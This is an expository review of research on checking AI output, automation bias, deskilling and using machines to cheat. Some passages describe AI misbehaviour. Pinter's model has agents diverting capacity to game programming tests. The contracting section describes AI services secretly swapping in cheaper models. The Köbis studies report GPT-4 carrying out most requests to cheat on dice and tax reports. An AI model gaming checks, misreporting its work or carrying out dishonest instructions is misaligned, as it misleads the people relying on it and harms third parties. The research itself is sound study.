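Huang and colleagues show how to fit the model to data from one clinician and 38 X-ray cases, counting a reading as right only if it matches expert opinion on all 14 conditions. The clinician was right in 17 cases (44.7 per cent) alone and 15 (39.5 per cent) with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right in 14 (36.8 per cent). In the model, the clinician therefore exposed about 9 per cent of the AI's errors and would do better without it. But this estimate of checking ability rests on the one-case difference between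 the AI alone and the clinician with the AI. They also left out cases in which the clinician overrode a correct AI reading, since their model assumes that checking never does harm. Before they adjusted for time spent on the interface, the clinician took longer with the AI than without it. They offer the exercise as an illustration, and it gives no reason to believe that real clinicians behave this way.

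### Whether checking becomes the bottleneck

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that the problem will spread through the whole economy. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) They say the cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow, but the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience, which are much harder to expand. The range of work that AI agents can do therefore grows faster than the range that people can afford to check, and checking comes to limit how much of the output is useful.

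Catalini and colleagues sort work by these two costs:

| | Affordable to verify | Unaffordable to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

The problem arises in the Runaway Risk Zone, where a firm can still profit by using AI without checking it, because the firm keeps the gains and other people bear part of the losses. The office manager was in the same situation on a smaller scale, with her firm bearing part of the losses.

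Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of good checkers to shrink. Junior staff learn to recognise mistakes by doing routine work, so a firm that automates this work may have nobody to promote in ten years. Senior staff also help to train the systems that replace them. Huang and colleagues treat the ability to check as fixed, so their model cannot capture this decline. But Catalini and colleagues also expect AI to help people practise and learn faster, which would increase the supply of checkers. Their theory doesn't settle which effect is larger, which is an empirical question.

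Verification depends on human time much more for some tasks than for others. Catalini and colleagues point out that the first popular AI systems produced chat, images and short pieces of code, which people could check in seconds. The owner can also make work easier to check by asking for it in a suitable form. For example, a holiday-pay figure takes less time to verify when every step is laid out. But a quick check may cover only part of what matters, as when someone confirms that a cited book exists but doesn't open it.

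People can also check a sample instead of everything, as an accountant might. If an AI system gets one calculation in ten wrong, the chance that 20 randomly chosen calculations are all correct is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent, so a sample of 20 will usually reveal the problem even among many thousands of calculations. Sampling is much worse at finding rare errors. If one calculation in a thousand is wrong, a sample of 20 will miss the problem 98 per cent of the time. Sampling also doesn't help a driver whose wrong payment was not in the sample. The amount of checking therefore need not grow in proportion to output when errors are common and each does little harm, but it may have to when a single error can ruin somebody.

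The most obvious way round the bottleneck is to have AI check AI. Catalini and colleagues warn that this creates false confidence, because AI systems can share blind spots. How much a second check adds depends on the overlap. Suppose each of two checks exposes half of all errors. If their failures are independent, together they expose

1 − (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.5) = 75 per cent.

If both checks miss exactly the same errors, the second adds nothing and the figure stays at 50 per cent. Huang and colleagues assume that checks are independent when they extend their model to several rounds, but this is unrealistic if the same AI model does every round.

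What the checker consults matters at least as much as whether it is human. A second language model that only reads a reference list may miss a title the first one invented, because the title looks plausible. A program that looks up each title in a library catalogue will catch many inventions, even if a language model operates it, because neither model wrote the catalogue. This automated check costs much less than paying a person to do it. Catalini and colleagues' argument is weakest where such a check is available and strongest for questions such as whether a dismissal is fair, where there is no catalogue to consult.

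### Output and review at a software company

Software companies record who wrote each change and who checked it, so they are a good place to look for a bottleneck. A programmer usually submits new code as a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can review before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one mid-sized company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year.

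The company reached the target after ten months. Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests each per month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, which is 2.09 times as many. Not all of the increase is due to AI. He and colleagues compared each developer with co-workers whose use of AI did not change in the same month. On their preferred estimate, output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI and reached 1.46 times its earlier level with accumulated use. Two other statistical methods gave smaller estimates of the average effect, which were not reliably distinguishable from zero, but He and colleagues think those methods understate a gain that grows over time.

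The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The gains were largest in newer code, where adopting AI raised output by 44 per cent. In repositories begun before 2022, the estimate was only 12 per cent and could be due to chance. The company's spending on its main AI tool rose more than tenfold per pull request. Per developer, it rose from $42 to $856 a month, which is still small compared with a programmer's salary.

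The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. If the share of pull requests that went without human review rose from 11 to 32 per cent while the total roughly tripled, about nine times as many changes now reach the product without a person looking at them. By the same arithmetic, human reviewers looked at more than twice as many changes as before.

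This is the bottleneck that Catalini and colleagues describe, but the damage they predict hasn't shown up so far. The share of changes that developers later undid did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss many defects and code that works today but will be hard to maintain. Bug fixes per developer grew faster than pull requests as a whole, 2.6 times compared with 1.8, and the data cannot show whether developers were fixing old mistakes or new ones. The company is also a favourable case because it had generous AI budgets and enthusiastic management. Earlier studies that He and colleagues cite found results ranging from a gain of 56 per cent on isolated tasks to a loss of 19 per cent among experienced open-source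 developers.

Evidence from other software projects also suggests that AI-assisted code gets less human attention, though AI is not always the reason. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. People other than the author reviewed pull requests with traces of AI less often than others, typically by 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when the analysis weights the figures by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive people account for much of it. Fewer than 30 per cent of changes from the most prolific contributors got a human review, whether or not those contributors used AI. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that in open-source projects, most pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without any explicit review. Those from people with little stake in the project went through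 faster and with less scrutiny than those from its core members. This is harder to explain as a sensible saving of effort, because a stranger's work should need more checking.

### Paying a delegate who can cut corners

A firm that hires an outside AI service also cannot see how the service does the work. Many AI companies charge by the token, a word or piece of a word that the model reads or writes. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, point out that a service paid this way has a reason to produce more text than the task needs, or to save money by secretly using a cheaper model. A mechanic is similarly tempted to do unnecessary work or charge for work he hasn't done.

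They study a contract that pays for results instead. The delegate chooses a model m and a number of tokens x, and the accuracy of the result is

q = M(1 − e^(−kx)),

where M is the highest accuracy the model can reach and k is how quickly extra tokens bring it there. The principal sees only the accuracy, and pays the delegate a share r of the value of the result. The delegate pays c for each token. It is worth using a model at all only if r is above τ = c/(Mk). Above that share, the delegate spends enough tokens to reach an accuracy of M(1 − τ/r). If only one model existed, the principal would do best by offering a share of √τ.

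With two models, the delegate may take the payment meant for the better one and use the cheaper one. Suppose that the cheap model has M = 60 and τ = 0.04, and the better model has M = 90 and τ = 0.09. (These figures are invented for the example.) The principal might offer √0.09, or 30 per cent, hoping for the better model and expecting to keep

0.7 × 90 × (1 − 0.09/0.3) = 44.1.

At 30 per cent, however, the delegate earns more with the cheap model, and the principal keeps only 36.4. The delegate switches to the better model when the share reaches about 42 per cent, and accuracy rises from 54 to 71 per cent. The principal then keeps about 41.2, more than the 38.4 she could get by settling for the cheap model and paying the 20 per cent share that suits it. So she should pay much more than the better model seems to require, because a smaller increase would only lead the delegate to use the cheap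 model slightly more carefully.

Sreenivas and Larson estimated accuracy curves for six pairs of publicly downloadable models on two sets of test questions, one in mathematics and one covering many subjects. They then had simple learning programs play the principal and the delegate, without giving them the theory. The programs settled on contracts and choices close to the predicted ones.

But test questions come with answer keys. To use the contract, the principal must know how accurate the work is, and the buyer of a credence good does not. If the owner can't tell whether legal advice is right, she can't base payment on it being right. Paying for results can replace checking how a delegate worked, such as which model it used, but somebody still has to check the result. Such a contract is most practical for tasks where the answer becomes known later at no extra cost, such as forecasting next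 month's fuel bill.

### Whether the market buys enough checking

If firms bear part of the cost of bad AI work, competition might push them to control it without outside help. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026), an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models an economy in which AI agents divide a firm's computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as finding a way to pass a programming test without solving the problem. He assumes that each agent pursues a mix of the firm's profit and a score for such apparent achievements.

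In this model, prices discourage the agents from diverting capacity. When they divert a lot of it, less useful AI work gets done, so firms want fewer employees to work alongside it and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful AI work more profitable, which encourages the agents to do more of it. The risk of a common loss works against this. The more capacity agents divert across the economy, the more likely it is that something goes wrong and destroys part of everyone's income. This risk makes useful work less rewarding but doesn't reduce the value of the scores.

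Pinter then lets owners pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to get credit for work it has not done. In the one-sector version of the model, owners do not necessarily buy too little verification, even though some of the benefit goes to other firms. When all firms verify more, useful production expands and wages rise, which reduces the return each owner expected. If there were no risk of a common loss, the economy would gain from a small coordinated cut in verification. With that risk, more verification also protects everyone else, so it can help or harm the economy overall.

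The result is different if firms pay for the extra verification by buying slightly less AI capacity. Better control of the agents makes up for the smaller capacity, so useful output stays about the same and less capacity is wasted. The risk of a common loss falls, and people are better off. This finding is more useful for a firm or regulator with a fixed budget, because the money for checking has to come from other spending, and extra AI capacity is a natural thing to cut.

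Pinter's result is consistent with the example of the office manager, who checks less than her employer wants, because Pinter asks whether employers themselves check less than society should want. It does show that Catalini and colleagues cannot simply assume that unregulated firms will verify too little. But the surprising half of the finding depends on the wage effect, which requires a fixed supply of workers whom every firm competes to hire. That half would matter much less to a hospital deciding whether to have someone check the AI's doses, because a mistake there mainly harms a patient.

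Nobody yet has good data on how much capacity AI agents divert. As a first step, Pinter asked four language models for estimates, three times each, and used their answers as inputs to the paper's model. With their central estimates, the agents divert between 1 and 6.6 per cent of capacity, and the yearly risk of a common loss is at most about 1.3 per cent. In some of their more pessimistic scenarios, that risk is near 68 and 83 per cent. Pinter calls the exercise exploratory and suggests estimating the figures from real data, which would require checking what the agents do against evidence other than an AI system's own report.

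## Accepting machine advice without checking it

The worker in Huang and colleagues' model knows exactly how often the AI is right, and skips a check only when checking would leave her worse off. Real people also skip checks that would take seconds and they would be glad to have made. Psychologists attribute much of this to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to assume nothing is wrong when it gives no warning, without using other available evidence.

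Suppose the owner buys software that checks attendance records and warns her of legal problems. If she dismisses the driver because the software recommends it, even though his sick notes are in the file, she makes a commission error. If she fails to notice his absences for illness because the software gave no warning about them, she makes an omission error.

Complacency is a closely related problem of attention. People who watch a system that nearly always works look at it less and less, so they notice its failures late or not at all. In a 2010 review, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that complacency and automation bias overlap, and many omission errors could be classed as either. But people also make commission errors while looking directly at evidence that the machine is wrong, and these are hard to describe as lapses in monitoring.

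An owner who reasonably decides that a check isn't worth making is not biased, even if she turns out to be wrong. Suppose one attendance record in 20 contains a legal problem, and the software flags 90 per cent of those records and 10 per cent of the others. If a record isn't flagged, the chance that it contains a problem falls from 5 per cent to about 0.6 per cent, so she has good reason to check it less carefully. Alberdi (2009) warns that calling such behaviour "over-reliance" can misdescribe its causes and lead to the wrong remedy. A fair experiment therefore has to give people better evidence than the machine's advice and make that evidence easy to consult.

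The owner might also have already decided to get rid of the driver and be using the software as an excuse. One way to find out is to tell her that the software often gets sick leave wrong. If she had trusted it, she would probably go back to the file, but if she wanted an excuse, she would not welcome the news and would have little reason to look.

### The flight simulator experiment

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an article about industrial plants, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that engineers automate a process because human operators make mistakes, then leave an operator to watch the automation and take over when it fails. She cited evidence that even a well-motivated person cannot watch effectively for something that hardly ever happens for much more than half an hour. An operator who rarely runs the plant by hand also gets out of practice, and has to take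 over just when the plant is behaving strangely.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people flying a simulated aircraft with and without a computer that monitored the instruments. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives details of what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students each completed eight short flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target and had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge went into the red. There were 100 such events.

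Half of the students had an aid that told them which button to press and when. It was right about 88 events, missed six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and the map were always right.

When the aid missed an event, students who had it failed to respond 41 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for students without an aid on the same six events. Students with the aid also followed 65 per cent of its wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map contradicted every one. Only one student followed none of them, while 23 per cent followed all six. Checking took only a glance at another part of the screen, but it meant looking away from a continuous joystick task.

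Exaggerated trust cannot be the whole explanation, because the students underestimated the aid. They thought it notified them of about 81 per cent of events, when the true figure was 94. They seem to have relied on its alerts to decide when to look, even though they knew it was fallible.

The students with the aid responded correctly to an average of 88.7 events out of 100, compared with 83.7 for the students without it. Even so, Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the experiment as a reason for alarm about cockpit design. Students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses over the 88 events it got right, and about 6 fewer over the 12 it got wrong. At those rates, the aid would reduce correct responses overall if it were wrong about more than one event in five, although students might watch the gauges more closely if it failed that often.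 In a real cockpit, one missed warning could matter more than a dozen correct responses to routine events.

### Doctors and puzzle solvers who received wrong answers

Language models give people a whole answer with reasons, and users often have no independent measurement to check it against. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested whether doctors would notice when such an answer was wrong. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and were free to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For one group, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. That group scored about 73 per cent on diagnosis, compared with about 85 per cent for the group that received unaltered recommendations.

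These doctors could have checked the advice. According to the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, the researchers intended the errors to be ones a trained doctor could identify. The doctors could also use ordinary medical references, so checking would mainly have taken time. But the trial compared bad advice with good advice and had no group without AI, so some of the 12-point gap may have arisen because doctors in the second group went without useful advice in three cases, not because the errors misled them.

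Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, included people who worked without AI. They used puzzles that tempt most people into a quick wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. Checking such an answer takes a few seconds of arithmetic and no special knowledge.

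In the first of three experiments, 121 people answered seven puzzles by themselves and another 238 could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random. People consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they adopted its answer 93 per cent of the time if it was right and 80 per cent if it was wrong.

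People without the chatbot answered 46 per cent of the puzzles correctly. Those with it answered 71 per cent correctly when it was right and 32 per cent when it was wrong. They also rated their confidence in their answers higher, at an average of 77 out of 100 compared with 65 for people without it, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

The figure of 80 per cent makes the effect look larger than it was. The chatbot's wrong answers were ones that tempt people anyway, so many who adopted them would have got the puzzle wrong without it. Having the chatbot available reduced accuracy by 14 percentage points on puzzles where it was wrong, and people consulted it on 53 per cent of those. If it had no effect on the puzzles where they didn't consult it, it turned a right answer into a wrong one in roughly 27 of every 100 consultations. That is still a large effect, given that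 people could have avoided these errors with a little arithmetic.

Shaw and Nave call the behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's answer as their own and stop reasoning. Their data show which answers people gave, but not how much they thought first. Someone who worked on the puzzle for a minute, got stuck and then accepted the chatbot's answer would look the same in the data as someone who never tried. People who said they trusted AI more followed its wrong answers more often.

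In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. Without AI, their accuracy was 33 per cent, compared with 47 per cent for people with no time limit. But people were poor at telling the chatbot's good answers from its bad ones even without a time limit, and adding one did not clearly make them worse at it.

### When a better aid makes people try less

If people stop checking because an aid is usually right, a more accurate aid could make them less careful. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), an experiment in which 181 professional recruiters each assessed 44 job applications. Some recruiters received recommendations from a more accurate AI and others from a less accurate one. Those with the better AI spent less time and effort on the applications and were more likely to accept its choice automatically. Their assessments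 were less accurate than those of recruiters with the worse AI. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the effect.

A better aid makes fewer errors to begin with, so its users have to become much less careful before results get worse. Suppose an aid is wrong 25 per cent of the time and its users catch half of the errors, which leaves a final error rate of 12.5 per cent. If a better aid is wrong 15 per cent of the time, its users would do worse only if they caught fewer than about 17 per cent of its errors. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, the loss of effort seems to have outweighed the gain in accuracy.

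Later evidence does not suggest that this usually happens, though little of it addresses the question directly. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which pathologists read tissue slides with and without an AI model. The model's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, or 2.3 per cent. Accuracy fell after the AI's help in 32 observations, and 12 met a strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. Those 12 amount to one in ten of the wrong predictions, a much lower rate of harm than in Shaw and Nave's puzzles.

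The pathologists had the slide in front of them and years of practice reading slides, so they could compare the prediction with their own impression with little effort. The trial shows that people can use a very accurate aid without following most of its rare mistakes. It had no group with a less accurate model, so it cannot show whether the pathologists would have tried harder with one.

### Rejecting good advice

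People also reject good machine advice. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), the psychologist Berkeley Dietvorst and his colleagues had participants choose between the forecasts of a statistical model and those of a person. Participants who had watched the model make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than those who had not, even when they had seen it outperform the person. They lost confidence faster in a model that made mistakes than in a person who did. In later experiments, people used an imperfect model more readily if they could adjust its forecasts, even if only slightly.

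The trade magazine Medical Economics reports that about three-quarters of studies on the subject find this aversion to machine advice, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Nikhil Agarwal and three co-authors found that giving professional radiologists AI predictions did not uniformly improve their diagnoses. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own, and treated the two as independent when both came partly from the same image. Unless somebody could correct these mistakes, it was best to give most cases to either the radiologist or the AI, and rarely to both.

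*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. The doctors would probably have scored higher if they had simply copied its answers. Ignoring good advice is therefore a danger alongside automation bias, and telling doctors to be more sceptical could make some of them worse. Medical Economics reports that a human double-check significantly reduced performance when the AI was better than the humans. Laws that require human oversight of AI decisions therefore do not guarantee better decisions.

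*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found that one group of doctors can commit both errors. Forty-six doctors answered medical questions first without help and then with a language model's answer, and their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They also judged whether the sources that the model cited supported its answer. The table compares answers that they judged to have at least one supporting source with answers that they judged to have none.

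| Situation | No supporting source | At least one supporting source |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor was wrong and adopted the model's correct answer | 34% | 77% |
| Doctor was right and resisted the model's wrong answer | 92% | 35% |

When the model gave no supporting source, the doctors ignored most of the advice that would have corrected them. When it gave a source but was wrong, they gave up most of their right answers. They had to consider each source, so they probably did some checking, but they may have checked only whether the source supported the model's answer and not whether that answer was right for the patient.

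Doctors adopted good advice 43 percentage points more often when it came with a supporting source, and bad advice 57 points more often. If the sources caused these increases, they would improve overall accuracy only when the model had at least a third more chances to correct a doctor than to mislead one. That is quite likely when the model knows more than its users. But the sources weren't assigned at random, and a wrong answer may already be more believable if the model can find a source that seems to support it.

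### Whether unaided skill declines

Bainbridge also worried that operators lose their skill through lack of practice. The most widely discussed evidence on AI comes from a 2025 paper by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* studied doctors who examine the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspicious spots on the screen. They then switched it on or off according to the date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others.

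| Period and method | Colonoscopies | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after, software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after, software on | 734 | 25.3% |

The drop from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent in unaided examinations is too large for chance alone to explain, and it remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex. It isn't strictly automation bias, because with the software off, the doctors had no advice to accept or check. They had to look carefully, as they had before the software was introduced.

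The centres also carried out nearly twice as many diagnostic colonoscopies in the second period, after Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022 and freed them to take more patients from their waiting lists. Those patients may have been less likely to have adenomas in ways that the adjustment missed, or the doctors may have hurried. Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long the doctors spent looking, and they list the rise in colonoscopies as a possible distortion.

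The third row shows that even with the software on, doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than before, though this difference could be due to chance. The software may have only partly made up for a decline in the doctors' own searching, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, so the doctors may have been missing mostly the less dangerous growths, but advanced ones are too rare for the study to settle this.

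If AI did cause the drop, the doctors probably still knew what an adenoma looks like. All 19 had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and they averaged almost 28 years of experience, which is a lot to lose in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who use AI may become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. Such a lapse might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. Trainees who learn with the software always on may never acquire the skill, but this study included no trainees.

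There is also evidence against a loss of skill. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a study of similar software by Okumura and colleagues, describes their results as reassuring. Doctors could well learn what to look for from software that marks growths they have overlooked. For now, it is reasonable to treat loss of skill in colonoscopy as a serious but unproven possibility. A trial could settle the question by randomly assigning doctors to work with or without the software for a year, then comparing how well the two groups perform without it.

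### Accountability, pay and feedback

The simplest remedy is to hold people accountable for their accuracy. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found less automation bias among students who were told they would be accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar result from a simulated combat task, where 52 students used an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid misidentified more targets, but this difference disappeared when they were held accountable.

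Making people accountable worked less well with professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots trained on computerised cockpits fly airline-type scenarios, and making them accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots already answer for their flying, so the experiment may have added little accountability, whereas students in a laboratory usually have nothing at stake. The pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation did check it more and made fewer errors, but this is only a correlation, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

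In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants 20 cents for each right answer, with a ticket in a $20 lottery, and told them after every puzzle whether they had got it right. These participants rejected 42 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, while those who got neither pay nor feedback rejected 20 per cent. The table shows the share of puzzles that each group answered correctly.

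| Group | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pay or feedback | 42% | 69% | 31% |
| Pay and feedback | 64% | 81% | 46% |

Pay and feedback improved performance in every condition, which is a good reason to use them, but there is no sign that they reduced the harm done by a misleading chatbot. With wrong advice, the unpaid group did about 12 percentage points worse than when working alone, and the paid group did about 19 points worse. The figures for working alone come from a single puzzle per person, so the apparent increase in harm may not be real. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback.

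Accountability can make the owner want to be right about the driver's sick leave, but it doesn't help her recognise a wrong answer about employment law. The students in the simulator had gauges that were always accurate. The owner would need an equivalent, such as the text of the statute or a lawyer.

### Judging first, training and explanations

People may notice a wrong answer more easily if they have already formed their own. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which laypeople and doctors deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before making their own judgement. The researchers had not expected to see this so clearly in experienced clinicians.

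Forming an independent judgement first gives little protection against a convincing mistake. The 46 doctors who answered medical questions all gave their own answers before they saw the model's, but they abandoned most of their right answers when a source seemed to support a wrong one. *AI Consilium* also summarises a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they used it for a first or a second opinion. Deferring to an AI that is usually right is often harmless, so the order matters less to the average result than to the cases where the AI is wrong.

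Judging first also uses up much of the time the AI was supposed to save. The owner would not do it for every spreadsheet formula, but it makes more sense for a dismissal. Before she opens the software, she can spend ten minutes writing down why the driver was absent and what worries her. Then, even if she can't judge the law, she will notice if the reply leaves out his illness.

Trained people can still accept wrong advice from a machine. All the doctors in Qazi and colleagues' trial had taken a course on using AI, but they still scored lower when its advice contained planted errors. Because they had all taken the course, the trial cannot show whether it helped. The students in the flight simulator were explicitly warned that the aid could be wrong, and still followed most of its wrong instructions. Alberdi argues that organisations tend to respond with training or new procedures, which do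 not address all the causes. For example, if someone misses a gauge because she is busy with a joystick task, giving her less to do at once may help more than another lesson about trust.

Explanations also have mixed results. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and pictures explaining the recommendations did not remove the effect. An explanation helps only if the user can spot what is wrong with it, and a fluent one may make the error more persuasive.

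Feedback is hard to get outside a laboratory, because nobody has a list of the correct answers. Airport security services insert images of fictitious weapons into X-ray scans to check whether screeners are paying attention and to tell them when they miss something. A firm could likewise have a lawyer plant a few mistakes in the AI software's reports and then tell the office manager which ones she missed. The firm would have to make sure that no planted mistake reached a driver.

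## Whether blame and guilt shift to AI systems

An owner who trusts her attendance software too much will accept its mistakes. She may also like the software because, if it recommends dismissing the driver, she can tell herself and anyone who asks that the decision wasn't really hers. People who delegate a decision to another person escape much of the blame when that person has a free choice. Software would be a more convenient scapegoat, since it is cheap, is always available and has no reputation to defend.

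People may hand moral decisions to machines in order to feel less responsible, they may behave worse when they do, and observers may then blame them less. Any of these claims could be true without the others. For example, someone might cheat through a machine because it is easy, feel as guilty as if she had lied in person, and be fully blamed when others find out.

### Cheating at dice through a machine

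The most thorough evidence is about behaviour. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) used a common test of honesty. A participant watches a die roll in private, reports the number and earns that many US cents. Over ten rolls, an honest person makes 35 cents on average, while someone who reports a six every time makes 60. The stakes are small, but earlier research found that cheating at this task predicts fare-dodging and deceptive selling.

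The researchers randomly assigned 597 people to one of four ways of reporting:

- Some reported the rolls themselves.
- Some wrote rules for a machine, stating which number it should report for each of the six possible rolls.
- Some trained a machine by choosing one of three sets of example reports. One set was honest, one contained only sixes, and one sometimes gave a higher number than the die had shown.
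- Some gave a machine a goal by setting a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

In a second study of 801 people, those offered a machine could turn it down and report the rolls themselves. The table shows how many people were honest. For the second study's machine conditions, it includes only those who chose to use the machine.

| How people reported | Share who were honest | 95% confidence interval, first study | Second study |
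|---|---|---|---|
| Themselves | about 95% | 90–98% | 93–99% |
| By writing rules | about 75% | 67–81% | 67–84% |
| By choosing examples | about 50% | 43–60% | 37–58% |
| By setting a goal | about 15% | 8–19% | 10–25% |

Köbis and colleagues think the instructions make the difference. People avoid lying partly because they don't want to see themselves as liars. To cheat with rules, a person has to write something like "if the die shows one, report six", which is clearly an instruction to lie. Someone who turns a dial towards profit never has to mention a false number, so she can tell herself that she only expressed a preference and the machine worked out the rest. This closely resembles the chosen ignorance in the "moral wiggle room" games of Dana, Weber and Kuang.

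The participants probably understood what the machine would do. When the researchers showed the sets of examples to a separate group, the most common prediction for each set was right.

The figure of 15 per cent needs some care because only one of the dial's seven positions asks only for accuracy, and people turning it at random would have landed there about 14 per cent of the time. But only a sixth of the rest would then have landed at the opposite end, whereas *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the research, indicates that at least a third of those who cheated with the dial cheated as much as they could. Köbis and colleagues also got the same main results when they compared the numbers reported instead of counting honest people.

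Honesty fell from 95 to 75 per cent among people who wrote explicit rules, which the researchers had not expected and vagueness can't explain. People may find it easier to write a dishonest rule in advance than to see a die land on one and type a six. Or they may find it easier to be dishonest when something else types the number. None of the four groups wrote rules and then carried them out in person, so the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

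Neither study included a human delegate. A sales director who tells her staff to hit the target and spare her the details is also giving a vague instruction, and it might corrupt her just as much. The studies do show that people cheat more through a machine than when they act themselves, and much more when they can leave the cheating unstated. Many real instructions to AI systems are similarly vague. The owner would probably never ask an AI agent to get rid of employees who fall ill, but she might ask it to bring down the cost of absences.

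### Asking a person or a language model to cheat

Language models allow a fairer comparison between human and machine delegates, because people can give both the same written instructions. Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions for the dice task, for a human delegate and for a machine. The writers said about a quarter of their instructions called for some cheating, much the same as when people wrote rules. There was no clear evidence that they asked machines to cheat more often than they asked humans.

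The researchers repeated the comparison with taxes. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers and then declared their income, 35 per cent of which went to the Red Cross as tax. This time they did want slightly more cheating from machines than from humans. On average, they intended machines to declare 82.9 per cent of the income and humans 85.0 per cent. Independent readers of the instructions could not detect the difference.

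The human and machine delegates, however, behaved very differently. In the dice task, 975 people acted as delegates and could earn a bonus for doing what their instructions were meant to achieve. The machine delegate was GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. The table uses figures from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development to show how often each carried out an instruction to cheat as much as possible.

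| Task | Human delegates | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Dice | 42% | 93% |
| Tax | 26% | 61% |

Both humans and GPT-4 followed more than 96 per cent of the honest instructions, so the human delegates weren't just careless. Many refused to cheat even though refusing cost them money. The gap between humans and GPT-4 also remained when Köbis and colleagues gave people the instructions meant for machines and gave machines the ones meant for people.

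Dishonesty can therefore increase without anybody becoming less honest. If a hundred people ask for maximum cheating on their taxes, 26 get it if they delegate to a human and 61 if they delegate to GPT-4. An employer who loses a bookkeeper who was reluctant to cheat loses a safeguard she may never have noticed, because his refusals depended on his conscience and weren't written into any procedure.

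Principals can also get dishonest results by choosing the right delegate, as they did in Hamman and colleagues' game. In a supplementary study, Köbis and colleagues let principals pick a delegate after seeing its past dice reports. Principals preferred dishonest delegates, both human and machine, and chose fully dishonest machines more often than fully dishonest people. Their written instructions did not clearly ask for more cheating from machines than from people, but they seemed more comfortable selecting a machine that cheats.

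### What warnings to the models changed

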